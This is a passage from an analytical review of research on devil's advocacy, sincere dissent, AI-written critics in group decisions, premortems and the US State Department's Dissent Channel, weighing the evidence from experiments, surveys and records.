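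It isn't clear why the advocates helped. Roberto acknowledged that nobody observed what they did during the discussions. The instructions also asked for something broader than opposition. A member who probes other people's reasoning may draw out a missing clue without arguing against anyone. A neutral chair with the same instructions might have done as well, perhaps with less friction.

A related experiment suggests that getting members to share facts is easier than changing how they judge them. *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006) compared an "advocacy" procedure with free discussion and found that the advocacy groups discussed more of the facts that all members knew and more of the facts that only one knew. But members may still judge those facts in light of their first preference, as participants did in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment. Waddell and colleagues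 warn that the gain they found may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that the members' starting information points more firmly to the wrong answer.

They also recommend devil's advocacy only for teams that already value critical thinking and constructive conflict. This advice is sensible for avoiding friction, but it rules out most insular groups, which need the criticism more.

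Hidden-profile experiments also overstate the value of any critic who opposes the group's first choice, because the researchers have arranged for that choice to be wrong. Suppose a critic persuades a group to drop 30% of the bad plans it favours and 10% of the good ones. If every favoured plan is bad, as in these experiments, the critic stops 30 bad plans in 100 and no good ones. If only 20 plans in 100 are bad, the critic stops 6 bad plans and 8 good ones, and is worth having only if carrying out a bad plan does at least a third more harm than giving up a good one. That would easily be true of an invasion or the release of a dangerous product, but not of many routine decisions.

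### Reviews and newer experiments

Interest in these methods spread from business schools to intelligence agencies. A 2004 US law requires intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, which are formal procedures that include devil's advocacy. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 of them and found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy. He also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. But a third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one agency said they never used the techniques. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, noted that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. The favourable evidence therefore shows that devil's advocacy can work in an experiment, but not how much it improves an agency's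 reports.

Few replications of the classic experiments seem to have appeared since 2020. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), on chatbots that challenge a group's opinion, still cites the Schweiger experiments of the 1980s. Much of the newer research assigns the critic's role to a language model instead of a person, so that no colleague has to take on an awkward job.

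*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model challenged the conclusions of teams making risk predictions. The teams examined the information more carefully, and their decisions could improve under the right conditions.

These artificial critics do not all do the same job. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a language model to identify the applicant a group currently prefers, pick a rival and give strong reasons for choosing the rival, in no more than 75 words and without inventing facts. The paper calls this a devil's advocate, but by Cosier's definition it is closer to dialectical inquiry, because the group receives an alternative along with the challenge. Anyone who pools the new experiments with the old ones will need to separate devil's advocacy from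 dialectical inquiry.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Most participants in the experiments were students, according to Fjermestad, and groups that meet only for an experiment have little shared history. This could make a devil's advocate look either less or more useful than in a real committee. Strangers have no old loyalties to protect, so they may already voice doubts that members of a close group would suppress, leaving a critic less to add. But strangers also haven't spent six months on the plan or promised it to a superior, so a good argument may be enough to change their minds. Schweiger's managers had more experience than students, but they too were deciding about a company that wasn't theirs.

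Short tasks also don't show what happens when one person has to object week after week. Colleagues may learn to discount the advocate, or the advocate may learn which objections are safe to make. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth more broadly doubts that someone playing a role can stimulate thought as a true dissenter does.

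The experiments end when the group makes its decision, so they measure how conflict can lower acceptance of the decision but not how lower acceptance affects how well people carry it out. People who have just heard the best case against their plan can reasonably lose some enthusiasm for it. That may make them watch for trouble, but it can also make them work less hard. If a critic makes a plan 10% better and the staff then carry it out 10% less well, the organisation ends up about where it started (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

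Above all, Fjermestad found that leadership, which plays a clear part in the case and field studies, is missing from the experiments. With no boss, members of a laboratory group who find an objection convincing can change the decision themselves, whereas Kennedy's advisers could only try to persuade him.

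## Experiments comparing assigned and sincere dissent

In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues at Berkeley published two experiments on whether an objection affects listeners differently when they think the speaker believes it. One theoretical reason to expect a difference is that a critic assigned to object would object to a good plan too. Nemeth was more interested in what people think about after hearing the objection.

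### The same arguments from two kinds of critic

In the first experiment, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people sat four to a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers had picked a case that inclined people toward low awards, and every participant initially favored less than $150,000.

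The researchers had also written all the messages each participant saw from the other three. Two of these supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. In one condition the third, "person B", agreed as well. In the other two, B argued for high compensation, either as B's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both, so any difference in how participants reacted had to come from what they believed about B.

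Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who believed B was sincere listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or someone's message, and considered both sides. Those who knew B was playing a role listed more thoughts supporting the low award they already favoured, which psychologists call bolstering.

Nobody had told these participants what the devil's advocate really thought, so they may have assumed that the advocate secretly agreed with them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the majority and that another held the dissenting view, but knew nothing about the third's beliefs. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and in every condition an accomplice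 of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments from a script. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions. Participants who heard that dissenter also did best on a measure of creativity that combined the number of solutions with their quality. What participants knew about the devil's advocate's beliefs made no difference. One advocate was known to believe the position and used the same words as the sincere dissenter, yet the benefit disappeared because the experimenter had asked for the argument. Nemeth suggests that playing a role doesn't show the courage of real dissent, and that people respond differently to someone they have no hope of persuading.

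If this holds in real meetings, a leader who learns that an adviser opposes the plan should let the adviser object in their own name, because making them the official devil's advocate might waste the objection.

Both experiments tested the appearance of sincerity, because even the "sincere" dissenter was following a script. This isolates one cause well but leaves out other differences between sincere and assigned dissenters. A real dissenter may know more than someone just assigned the role, and may work harder on the case. The difference between sincere and assigned dissent could therefore be larger in practice than the one Nemeth measured. Her account gives no sample sizes, so it shows the direction of the effects but not how precisely the experiments measured them.

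### Whether devil's advocacy does harm

Spirituality & Health introduces Nemeth's article with the claim that playing devil's advocate can lead to bad decisions. This is a stronger claim than that sincere dissent works better, because it implies that some groups would be better off with no critic.

The bolstering result doesn't show that the devil's advocate made people more one-sided. Suppose people listed six thoughts in favour of their own position after facing the devil's advocate and four after facing the sincere dissenter. If people who heard no dissent also listed six, the devil's advocate had no effect and the sincere dissenter made people more balanced. If they listed four, the devil's advocate made people more one-sided. The experiment included participants who heard no dissent, but on this measure Nemeth reports only the comparison between the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter.

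Bolstering is also not always a mistake. A personal injury case has no correct award, and someone who thinks of further reasons for a low one may be right. The devil's advocates in the second experiment did not produce the sincere dissenter's benefit, but this does not mean they did harm. Neither experiment measured the quality of a group's decisions, whereas in Schwenk's averages groups with a devil's advocate decided better than groups with only an expert's report.

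The evidence supports the claim that an assigned critic is a weak substitute for a sincere one. The most plausible danger seems to be false reassurance, in which a group hears a devil's advocate, believes it has heard the other side, and stops looking for people who hold the opposing view. Nemeth's experiments couldn't detect this because her participants had no such people to look for.

### Groups whose members really disagree

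A leader cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but can choose group members who already disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested this approach with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They formed groups of three in which either everyone favoured the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

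The researchers measured bias in the information groups sought, because groups tend to look for material that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy did. Part of the effect seems to run through confidence, which is plausible because people who are less sure they are right have more reason to look at evidence against their view. The experiment is a useful check on Nemeth's work because the participants were working adults and the dissenters meant what they said. But with 67 groups across four conditions, it could detect only fairly large differences, and a less biased search doesn't guarantee a better choice.

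Assigned and sincere dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. The researchers first asked participants how they would divide money between two alternatives, then used the answers to form like-minded and mixed groups of three. In some groups, one member played devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the mixed groups that had a devil's advocate.

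This seems to conflict with Nemeth's finding that assigning the role to a true believer removes the benefit. One possible explanation is that Nemeth's dissenters kept arguing because they were following a script, while a real minority may give up after losing the first vote. A formal role would then keep the disagreement going through later decisions. This explanation is a guess, and the result comes from a single experiment. Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational, since cutting an investment after a loss is sometimes the wrong decision.

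The best evidence on the quality of decisions comes from a hidden-profile experiment. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the information so that each member knew three good and three bad points about C, and four good and only two bad points about each of the others. Most students therefore started with a wrong choice. The researchers asked for these first choices and used them to form the groups.

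| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right, which fits Nemeth's view that a mistaken dissenter can still improve other people's thinking. The recordings show that it may have helped by changing the discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for like-minded groups. In one like-minded group, members mentioned no information. They told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and ended the discussion. Longer and fuller discussion explained most of the benefit of disagreement,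 and a less one-sided choice of facts explained some of the rest. It didn't matter whether one member disagreed with two or all three disagreed with each other.

The table makes the benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong look more certain than it is. If one more like-minded group had found the right pilot, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it. In their experiment, groups with two opposed factions solved the problem 12% of the time, and groups without factions 24%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had better control over who disagreed with whom, so their result deserves more weight, but almost three-quarters of the groups in which everyone was wrong still failed.

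Having one member who was right made a larger difference, and the statistical evidence is much stronger. This is a reason to choose committee members who may know something the others don't, and not only people who like to argue. It also gives a rough idea of what to expect from a devil's advocate. An advocate can force a group to keep talking, which was most of the benefit of mistaken dissent, but is unlikely to start out with the right answer if they know only what the rest of the group knows.

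### Disagreement among top managers

Evidence from real companies is less favourable to dissent. In *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018) combined data from 78 articles on "strategic dissent", meaning differences in what a company's top managers believe about its strategy or want from it. They concluded that such differences damage relationships among the managers, disrupt how they share and use information, and worsen the company's outcomes. They wrote that their analysis "put to rest the notion" that strategic dissent benefits organisations.

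These conclusions rest mainly on correlations. Path analysis estimates the strength of each link in a causal chain that the researchers have proposed, but it can't show that the causes run in the proposed direction. Managers may disagree because the company is doing badly, since more people question the strategy and suggest different alternatives when sales collapse.

A third factor can also produce the correlation by itself. Suppose 100 companies are in stable markets, where 70% do well, and 100 are in shrinking markets, where 30% do well, whether or not their managers agree. Managers disagree in 20 of the companies in stable markets and in 60 of those in shrinking ones, because hard problems divide people. Then 40% of the companies with divided managers do well, against 57% of the others, even though disagreement has no effect. Researchers can adjust for market conditions, but only as well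 as they can measure them.

Strategic dissent also differs in two ways from what Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt studied. First, it includes differences in goals, and in Che and Kartik's model a leader gains from advisers who disagree about the facts, not from those who only have different goals. Second, it describes what managers think, and a team can be deeply divided without anyone raising an objection in a meeting.

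By contrast, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues mention correlational studies, many of them on groupthink, in which groups with more dissent made better decisions. Many of those studies relied on people's ratings of past decisions, and raters who believe that good groups argue may remember more argument in the groups that succeeded. Samba and colleagues' result is still a good reason for caution. Laboratory groups split up after an hour or two, but top managers who fall out have to keep working together, and their resentment may outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

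### Critics written by AI

A language model used as a critic is an extreme case of assigned dissent, because its listeners know it was instructed to object. The newer experiments therefore test whether an objection can work when nobody in the group appears to believe it.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw an AI system's prediction, which was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for one class of defendants that the researchers had excluded from its training data. A separate language model helped groups better judge when to rely on the prediction if it challenged the prediction and answered members' arguments, but had no significant effect on that judgment if it challenged the group's majority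 opinion.

The groups with the more successful critic also performed best on the task, but their members gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. This resembles the older experiments, in which a devil's advocate had a clearer advantage over an unchallenged expert's report than over a frank discussion. People may find it easier to give up an outside recommendation than their own opinion.

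Dissent is harder for people who rank below the rest of the group. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups from 96 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions favoured a safe option, and one "junior", whose instructions favoured a bold one. Participants believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. For the decision with AI, a language model in half the groups posted its own counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

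The AI had little influence on the decisions, but its effects on the juniors were larger. According to *Voice for the Voiceless*, an earlier draft of the paper, groups chose the seniors' preferred option 79% of the time in one task and 83% in the other. Neither task had a right answer, so the figures show only that the seniors usually got their way, not that the groups decided badly.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI wrote its own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's messages |
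|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling safe to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

The private channel, meant to protect the juniors, made them feel less safe. Interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and a junior reported feeling intimidated when an opinion sent through the AI got no recognition. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes the result as a kind of invisibility, in which the system hides the author and the audience then discounts the message because it seems machine-written.

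This is almost Nemeth's experiment in reverse. Her participants took a script seriously when they thought a person believed it, while Lee's seniors ignored a colleague's view when they thought it came from a machine. In both cases, the apparent source seems to have mattered more than the real one. The comparison is imperfect because the AI reworded the juniors' messages, and one junior complained that it argued too weakly. A stronger model than GPT-4o, which this experiment used, might argue better, but that wouldn't help with seniors who ignore it because it's an AI.

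The AI's own counterarguments did better, perhaps because they made juniors feel less alone in disagreeing, as one junior reported. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth said that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that even a mistaken challenger frees other people to disagree. An AI critic could therefore be useful without persuading anyone, if it makes it easier for a human to object. But only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI, so the averages in the table are rough. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* also reports that AI counterarguments made people more satisfied, but it isn't independent confirmation. Its 12 groups appear to be half of the same 24, since the juniors' safety ratings with the AI have the same average and spread in both papers.

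Hiding the fact that a critic is an AI doesn't seem to be enough to give it the benefits of sincere dissent. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), Yan, Han and colleagues had 905 people work in teams of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI members. People were poor at spotting them. Contrarian AI members lowered their teammates' psychological safety and the quality of the discussion, while supportive ones improved the discussion. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that contrarian AI members also made people less satisfied with their teamwork and left creative performance about the same. These AI members kept challenging people throughout a short chat, so the results may reflect the effects of a tiresome teammate more than those of a well-timed objection.

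*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports the most encouraging result on decisions. In the study, 138 groups of three tried to pick the best of three job candidates from information scattered among the members. Without AI, 33% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 57% with AI, although the AI didn't know which candidate was best. But the AI also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak, so the gain can't be credited to its work as devil's advocate. Members' information pointed them to different candidates, so many groups probably had real disagreement from the start. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right person, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the AI helping members settle disagreements, which is nearly the opposite of a devil's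 advocate's job.

Other experiments with AI facilitators have been less successful. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a similar task with 281 groups of five. Their facilitator got people to share more information but did not reliably lead them to better decisions. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people work in groups of three to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly improve agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred the discussions with AI, mainly because they found them more inclusive, although measures of participation did not improve. An organisation that adopts an AI critic because its staff like it could likewise overestimate how much it broadens participation, and might not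 notice which way the AI was shifting their decisions.

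## Experiments on premortems

In a premortem everyone criticises the plan, including the people who wrote it, whereas a devil's advocate, whether a person or a language model, argues against the rest of the group.

### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein set out the steps of a premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one new reason until the lists are used up. The manager then reviews the reasons for ways to strengthen the plan. Process Excellence Network recommends dealing with the two or three most worrying reasons immediately and holding another meeting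 about the rest.

Premortems might work for two reasons. First, people seem to find more causes for an event they treat as settled, and a premortem has them explain a failure as if it had already happened, whereas an ordinary critique has them consider what might go wrong. Second, someone who lists reasons for failure when the leader has asked for them is, in Klein's words, "pulling in the same direction as everyone else". Patty McDermott (2023) remembers a meeting that Klein ran when she was a new graduate, where she felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. In many meetings, the same pressure would have led a newcomer to agree with the plan.

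Klein gives the example of a team building software for military planners. One member sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, then said in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers then revealed that they already had a much faster method, which they had been reluctant to mention. However, this is a success story chosen by the method's inventor.

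A leader learns nothing from the mere existence of a list, just as with an assigned critic's objection, but could learn something from overlap between the lists. If five out of eight people, each writing alone, name the same weakness, that is better evidence than one person naming it, unless all five got it from the same briefing. Klein's procedure loses this information because each person has to read out a different reason. A leader could keep it by collecting the lists and counting how many people named each weakness.

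### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein supported the claim about certainty with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, a summary of the research, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, and the study did not assess the quality of those reasons. Klein, however, wrote that people who picture an event as having already happened become 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

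Many later writers kept Klein's version or went beyond it. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the word "correctly". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* says that the accuracy of identifying future outcomes rose by 30%. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* turns a count of reasons into a probability, telling readers that they have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes if they imagine that an event has already occurred.

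The extra reasons could all have been far-fetched. Mitchell and her colleagues were more careful than the people who cite them, writing only that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision-making", in a passage that the Journal of Accountancy quotes.

### Effects on confidence

Premortems are popular, but little research has tested them. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, found 278,000 Google results for the technique, but the five studies he described made up most of the research since Klein's article.

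In one of the five, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or were in a control group. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. The students who listed only cons were also looking for faults, so assuming failure seems to have an effect beyond that of ordinary fault-finding.

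The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. They may have fixed real problems, or writing a remedy next to each problem may have reassured them even if the remedies were poor. Confidence ratings can't show which explanation is right.

In a 2020 poster, *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Elizabeth Veinott tested whether imagining success would have the same effect as imagining failure. They gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach, under which everyone had five days to change their password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some did a "promortem", in which they imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, by a large margin for a psychology experiment (0.81 standard deviations). Only the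 premortem group differed from the control group, so imagining the future isn't enough by itself to lower confidence.

Their other experiment compared premortems done alone with premortems done in groups, using 43 students, and found no significant difference in confidence. The poster reports an F statistic of 0.85 and a p-value of 0.772, but that F would give a p-value of about 0.36. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, though the difference isn't significant either way. With about 21 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it leaves open whether the group discussion, which is half of Klein's procedure, contributes anything.

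Thinking of reasons for failure may not be enough to lower confidence. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried and failed to replicate a 2004 finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. The students considered only that they might do badly, not that they already had, so the result doesn't contradict the premortem experiments, but it is a reason to try replicating those too.

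*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), presented as a poster in 2021, has by far the largest samples. The researchers ran a pilot and three preregistered studies, whose plans they had recorded in advance. Across the four, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants in the premortem condition imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others did the same for a good outcome or for one that the researchers left open, or did no such exercise.

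The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. It also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. *Problems with Premortems* calls this a self-serving bias. In the sports studies, these explanations may have been partly accurate, since people predicting a basketball game can't affect the result. The bias is more worrying for health goals, and it would be worse still in an insular group, which could list only hostile rivals and bad luck as causes and never examine its own assumptions.

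Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. People who had done a premortem were no more likely to take that chance.

### When lower confidence is an improvement

In most of these experiments, a fall in confidence counts as a success, but it makes an estimate more accurate only if the team was overconfident by more than half the size of the fall. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of working and a premortem lowers the team's estimate by 20 percentage points. A team that started at 90% ends at 70%, which is much closer to the truth. A team that started at 70% ends at 50%, which is just as far off but too low instead of too high. A team that started at the correct 60% ends at 40% and may drop a plan worth trying.

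Groups may be overconfident at the point when they hold premortems. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) argues that people distort information while making a decision and end up too confident. (Russo also worked on the 1989 study.) Insular groups are probably more prone to this overconfidence than most. But a board that is already nervous about a project might need the opposite exercise. The University of Delaware's *The Dreaded Group Project* describes research in which teams that expected to do badly took more risks to catch up, and tended to perform worse as a result.

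A premortem that lowers confidence in every plan by 20 points doesn't help a leader choose between them, even if the reduction is the right size, because the plans stay in the same order. To help, it would have to lower confidence more in bad plans than in good ones. Testing that requires plans or predictions whose results researchers can check, such as sports predictions.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a version of the exercise that covers errors in both directions. A language model must imagine that the consensus forecast on a question was much too high, and separately that it was much too low, and explain each mistake. Human planners could likewise imagine both that they went ahead with a plan and regretted it and that they cancelled one that would have worked.

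### Effects on plans and performance

A few experiments measured outcomes other than confidence. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets from an officer training programme at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. A fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment gives the number of cadets as 52. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, and were less likely to get stuck on one approach. The course took no longer overall.

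This study of cadets is the best evidence that premortems improve what people do. Each team served as its own comparison, so differences in ability between teams matter less. The cadets also carried out their plans, which almost nobody did in the devil's advocate experiments. However, the study compared premortems with the cadets' usual routine, and any new exercise that made them stop and think might have helped. The effects of a bad plan also show within minutes in a field challenge, but may take years to show in a company.

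Later experiments at the same university compared the premortem with imagining a worst case, which was a harder test. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions when 72 people assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task. In another experiment, 82 people assessed a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. The experiments differed in other ways, but if this pattern holds, the premortem's advantage is smallest for plans that people made themselves, where organisations most need it.

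The most careful study of the quality of the reasons is an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which *The premortem* describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan, based on a real case, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or brainstorming. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes. They also identified more of the serious risks that the planners in the real case had missed.

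That last comparison comes closer than the 1989 study to showing that people "correctly identify" reasons for failure, because the historical case supplied a list of right answers. But it involved only about 20 teams, and they had no stake in the torpedo. Dickinson also describes an experiment with 111 auditors at a large accounting firm, in which premortems beat brainstorming on the number and quality of fraud risks identified.

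Finding a risk doesn't always lead a team to change its plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long video game project. Early in the year, the teams' premortems produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were about excessive complexity, such as too many levels, yet few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no comparison teams that skipped the premortem, so we can't tell whether the exercise caused even this small change. But the result resembles Gandhi's, and I know of no group trial since 2023 that contradicts it.

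In advice to executives, Koller and Lovallo say that a premortem comes after the decision to go ahead and is meant to reduce a project's risks, not to reverse the decision. They think this is part of why people speak freely. But this focus on reducing risks also limits how much a premortem can help an insular group, whose worst mistake may be to go ahead at all. A premortem on the Bay of Pigs landing might have produced a better escape route for the exiles without stopping the invasion.

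People who use premortems are often enthusiastic about them. Jim Miller led an outside team that reviewed American military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007. Writing for the Atlantic Council with Todd Rosenblum, he reported that in a couple of dozen reviews, a premortem "never failed" to teach the team something new. That is believable, but it is weak evidence for the method, because almost any hour spent listing a plan's weaknesses will turn up something new.

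### Misuse on Wall Street

In 2019 Klein and two finance professors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*. An episode of the Capital Allocators podcast with all three, *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, presents the paper as a detailed guide to doing the exercise properly. The complaint in the subtitle is plausible, since a busy investment committee could easily turn a premortem into one more list of risks at the end of a memo.

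Defenders of the premortem can explain away any disappointing result by saying that the method was misused. Gandhi's participants, for instance, worked alone on their own predictions and goals and had to list only two reasons, so a defender could say that this wasn't a real premortem. But some of the favourable evidence has the same weakness. Keysor and her colleagues also tested premortems that students did alone, and the cadets used a shortened version. Anyone who rejects Gandhi's studies because participants worked alone would also have to reject favourable studies of individuals.

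The method is still testable, because Klein described its steps in a 2007 article. Researchers can agree on the steps before an experiment, check that people followed them, and remove one at a time. If premortems work because the failure is presented as certain, groups told that the plan *has* failed should do better than groups told that it *might* fail, with everything else the same. If they work by making it socially safe to speak, they should help most in groups whose members are afraid to do so, and do little for strangers in a laboratory.

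An organisation deciding whether to adopt premortems needs to know how much they help when its own staff run them, including when staff run them carelessly. Suppose a properly run premortem improves 10 plans in 100, a careless one improves none, and staff run only three in ten properly. The organisation will then improve 3 plans in 100 rather than 10.

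## Records and surveys of official dissent channels

American diplomats who object to policy risk their careers, unlike the participants in experiments on devil's advocates and premortems. Since the Vietnam War, the State Department's Dissent Channel has let diplomats send disagreement to the secretary of state without waiting for a leader to call a meeting or appoint a critic. The channel's files cover half a century of real decisions but have no comparison group, so they are better evidence of how staff and leaders behave than of how much the channel improves policy.

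### Origins and rules

In 1970 a group of diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the American invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior State Department official in the middle of the night to demand that the signers be fired, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel* by Berndt, a department historian, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel. The signers kept their jobs. In February 1971 the department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement, but didn't specify who should read it or reply. New instructions that November still didn't require anyone to act on a dissent, and the chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected. In April 1972 the department formally created the channel and put the secretary's Policy Planning Staff in charge of it.

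The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, sets out the detailed procedure. Only US citizens employed by the department or by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) may use the channel, so contractors, retired staff and foreign citizens may not. The rule excludes a large group, because locally employed embassy staff made up two-thirds of the department's workforce in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017). Many of them are foreign citizens who know their countries far better than a diplomat on a short posting.

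A message must concern foreign policy, and its author should already have tried the ordinary routes. The author needs nobody's approval to send it. An ambassador who receives a message must forward it promptly, even if they disagree with it. The Policy Planning Staff then gives copies to the secretary and four other officials, acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Supervisors may not hold a message against its author in an evaluation. The department's inspector general investigates reports of reprisal, and the penalties range from a letter of reprimand to dismissal and, in rare cases, prosecution.

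On paper, a senior official reads the dissent and the dissenter gets an answer, but nobody has to investigate whether the dissenter is right. The staff who draft the answer work for the secretary whose policy the dissenter is criticizing. The rules also provide no appeal against a poor answer.

### How often diplomats use it

Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files. Diplomats sent almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977.

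A much lower figure, 123, often appears as the total for the channel's first four decades, which would mean about three messages a year. The number seems to come from *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984), in which the journalist Kai Bird counted only the messages sent by November 1984. Later writers applied his number to a longer period. According to the Congressional Research Service, internal sources put the total above 200 by 1995, so the three counts are consistent given their different dates. Bird may also have missed a few messages, since he gives 28 for 1977 instead of 33.

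Even nine messages a year is very few for a department that had about 25,000 foreign and civil service employees in 2017. That is about one message a year for every 2,800 employees, although some messages have many signers.

By 1983 the yearly count of dissent messages had fallen to five, and officials disagreed about what this meant. Alfred Atherton, then head of the Foreign Service, suggested to Bird that it might be a sign of success, since diplomats had other ways to express alternative views. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the Open Forum, blamed fear. Either could be right, since diplomats might send few dissent messages because they argue freely in meetings or because they are frightened.

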